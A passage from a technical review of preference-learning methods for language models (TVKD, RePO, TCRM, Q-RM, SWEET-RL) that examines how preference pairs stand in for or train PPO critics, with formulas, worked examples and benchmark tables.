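Here α sets the teacher's influence. Kwon and colleagues justify the extra term by the theorem that reward shaping of this kind leaves the best policy unchanged. But over a whole answer, the changes in the teacher's V add up to its value at the end minus its value at the prompt, and the prompt's value cancels between the two answers. The teacher therefore contributes only one number per pair and no guidance about individual tokens.

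Suppose the student's log-probabilities favour the preferred answer by 0.5, and α is 0.5. Without the teacher, the pair's weight in the update is σ(−0.5) = 0.38. The weight rises to 0.50 if the teacher's final V is 1 higher for the preferred answer, and falls to 0.27 if it is 1 lower. The student therefore learns more from pairs where the teacher's V is higher for the preferred answer. The theorem would require V to be the same at the end of every answer, in which case the extra term would have no effect.

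The main experiment used a teacher model with 8 billion parameters to train a Llama model with 1 billion. ADPA is an earlier distillation method in which the teacher scores the student's answers.

| | DPO | ADPA | TVKD | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench score, DPO-MIX data | 3.70 | 3.73 | 3.97 | 5.74 |
| MT-Bench score, HelpSteer2 data | 3.77 | 3.57 | 3.98 | 5.63 |
| Win rate against ADPA, DPO-MIX data (%) | 47.0 | 50 | 52.2 | 73.1 |
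| Win rate against ADPA, HelpSteer2 data (%) | 44.5 | 50 | 54.9 | 72.9 |

TVKD did best among the students on both datasets but closed only about an eighth of the gap between DPO and the teacher on MT-Bench. A language model judged the answers in all four rows.

The gain probably doesn't come from accurate values. The teacher's value term identified the preferred answer only 25.8% of the time, compared with 19.6% for plain log-probabilities and the 50% expected from guessing. Replacing V with the gap between the probabilities of the teacher's two most likely tokens, which isn't a value estimate, gave an MT-Bench score of 3.90, almost as good as the 3.97 with V. Part of the problem may be that the level of the logits is arbitrary, so DPO doesn't determine the V that TVKD computes from them. Preferences train the teacher and the student here rather than correcting a critic, and the teacher's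 logits are used in place of one.

### RePO and the model that wrote the answer

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* changes DPO's score instead of adding a teacher. Its method, Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), takes the value of the text so far under the best policy and subtracts the Q-value of the next step under the policy that wrote the answer. Unlike the regret model of Knox and colleagues, RePO also counts the writer's later mistakes. The practical score for a step is

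α × ( log[π/π_ref] for this step + average of log[π/μ] over the rest of the answer )

where μ is the probability that the writer gave each token. The first term is DPO's. If the writer gave every later token a probability of 50% and the model in training gives it 25%, the second term is log 0.5 = −0.69. A variant called RePO_det sets μ to 1 for answers whose writer is unknown. Neither version fits a value function, so preferences again replace the critic. Adding a constant to the values doesn't change the regret, which makes the method robust to an unknown level but unable to recover it.

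The table compares RePO with DPO and with KTO, which learns from labels of single answers as good or bad.

| Test and model size | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat), 1.7 billion | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Arena-Hard (chat), 4 billion | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), 1.7 billion | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), 4 billion | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
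| MATH (competition problems), 1.7 billion | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| MATH (competition problems), 4 billion | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 |

RePO improves on DPO, and it had the highest raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2, another chat test, at both model sizes. But KTO did better than RePO on all five mathematics tests with the larger model. RePO's lead over DPO is also uncertain, because a later table in the same paper gives DPO 63.7% on MATH with the larger model, which would cut the lead on that test from 8.9 points to 1.8.

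Another experiment cut off the ends of correct solutions and labelled the shortened versions as worse. Adding 30,000 such pairs raised DPO's score on GSM8K from 72.6% to 77.7% with the smaller model and left RePO's almost unchanged, so RePO already seems to favour finished solutions. The argument for regret is based on how people judge, but the chat experiments used synthetic preferences and the mathematics pairs came from checking answers.

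### Training a language-model critic on pairs

Nikulkov's method, TCRM, brings preferences closest to the critic in PPO. An ordinary reward model learns only from its output at the last token, so its outputs at earlier tokens are mostly noise. TCRM keeps the Bradley–Terry loss on the last token and adds two squared-error terms. One pulls each earlier output towards the final score, and the other pulls it towards the output at the next token. These are the two standard ways to train a value function. If half the answers with a given beginning score 2 and half score 0, the output for that beginning should settle at 1.

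With a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy at picking the better of two answers from their first halves alone rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on whole answers stayed at about 93.5%. In the same experiment, a reward model trained in DPO's style reached 78.3% on half-answers, well above chance, which gives some support to the token-level reading of DPO. Its accuracy on whole answers was only 82.6%.

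The trained network can serve as both reward model and critic in PPO. Using it without further training reduced peak memory by 27% and time per step by 19%, with similar scores from a reward model. In a separate comparison by a language-model judge, a version with a small trainable add-on won 33.7% of the time and the standard system won 34.3%. An ordinary critic needed 20 to 30 steps to become accurate, while this one was useful from the start.

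Preferences here train the reward and the critic together. The critic's target for a partial answer is the network's own score for the finished answer, so the preferences don't provide an independent check on the critic. Its values also reflect how answers in the training data tended to continue, rather than how the current policy would continue them. Nikulkov found that these values only approximate the expected score, and that the errors shrink as the answer gets longer.

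Two other methods learn scores for tokens or turns from preference pairs. In *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) object that DPO ties a token's reward to the probability of writing it, and show a case where DPO gave large rewards to line breaks and overlooked the key numbers. Their method, Q-RM, trains a separate network to score each token, using a Bradley–Terry loss that compares the average scores of two answers. If the best policy is almost deterministic, differences between these scores match differences between optimal Q-values. PPO then uses the scores in place of Q-values and trains its value network to predict them instead of the return. With PPO, Q-RM raised average accuracy in mathematics by 5.85 points compared with a reward model that scores only whole answers. The whole-answer model could produce a worse policy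 even when it predicted preferences better.

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic for conversations of up to ten turns in which an agent works with a collaborator to write code or design a web page. The critic sees the reference solution, but the agent does not. The critic scores each turn by the average log-probability of its tokens, and learns to predict advantages directly through a Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of whole conversations. The policy then learns from these scores. This raised success and win rates by 6 percentage points over other multi-turn methods. The critic learns from pairwise comparisons, but a language model played the collaborator, and the results were scored by hidden tests or similarity to the reference page rather than by human judgments.

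Adding a pairwise loss doesn't always improve a critic that already has value labels. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports a test in which researchers trained critics on success rates from sampled continuations, then added a penalty for misranking two points in the same solution. The penalty made no measurable difference in any of 16 comparisons. Its pairs came from the same labels as the ordinary loss, so they contained no new information. The same is true of the preferences that DFA generates from its own critic. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) describes mixed results elsewhere, including one mathematics system where pairwise training beat regression on Q-values. A person's choice between two next steps from the same partial answer would add new information about the ranking that PPO critics get wrong most often. None of the experiments above included such choices.
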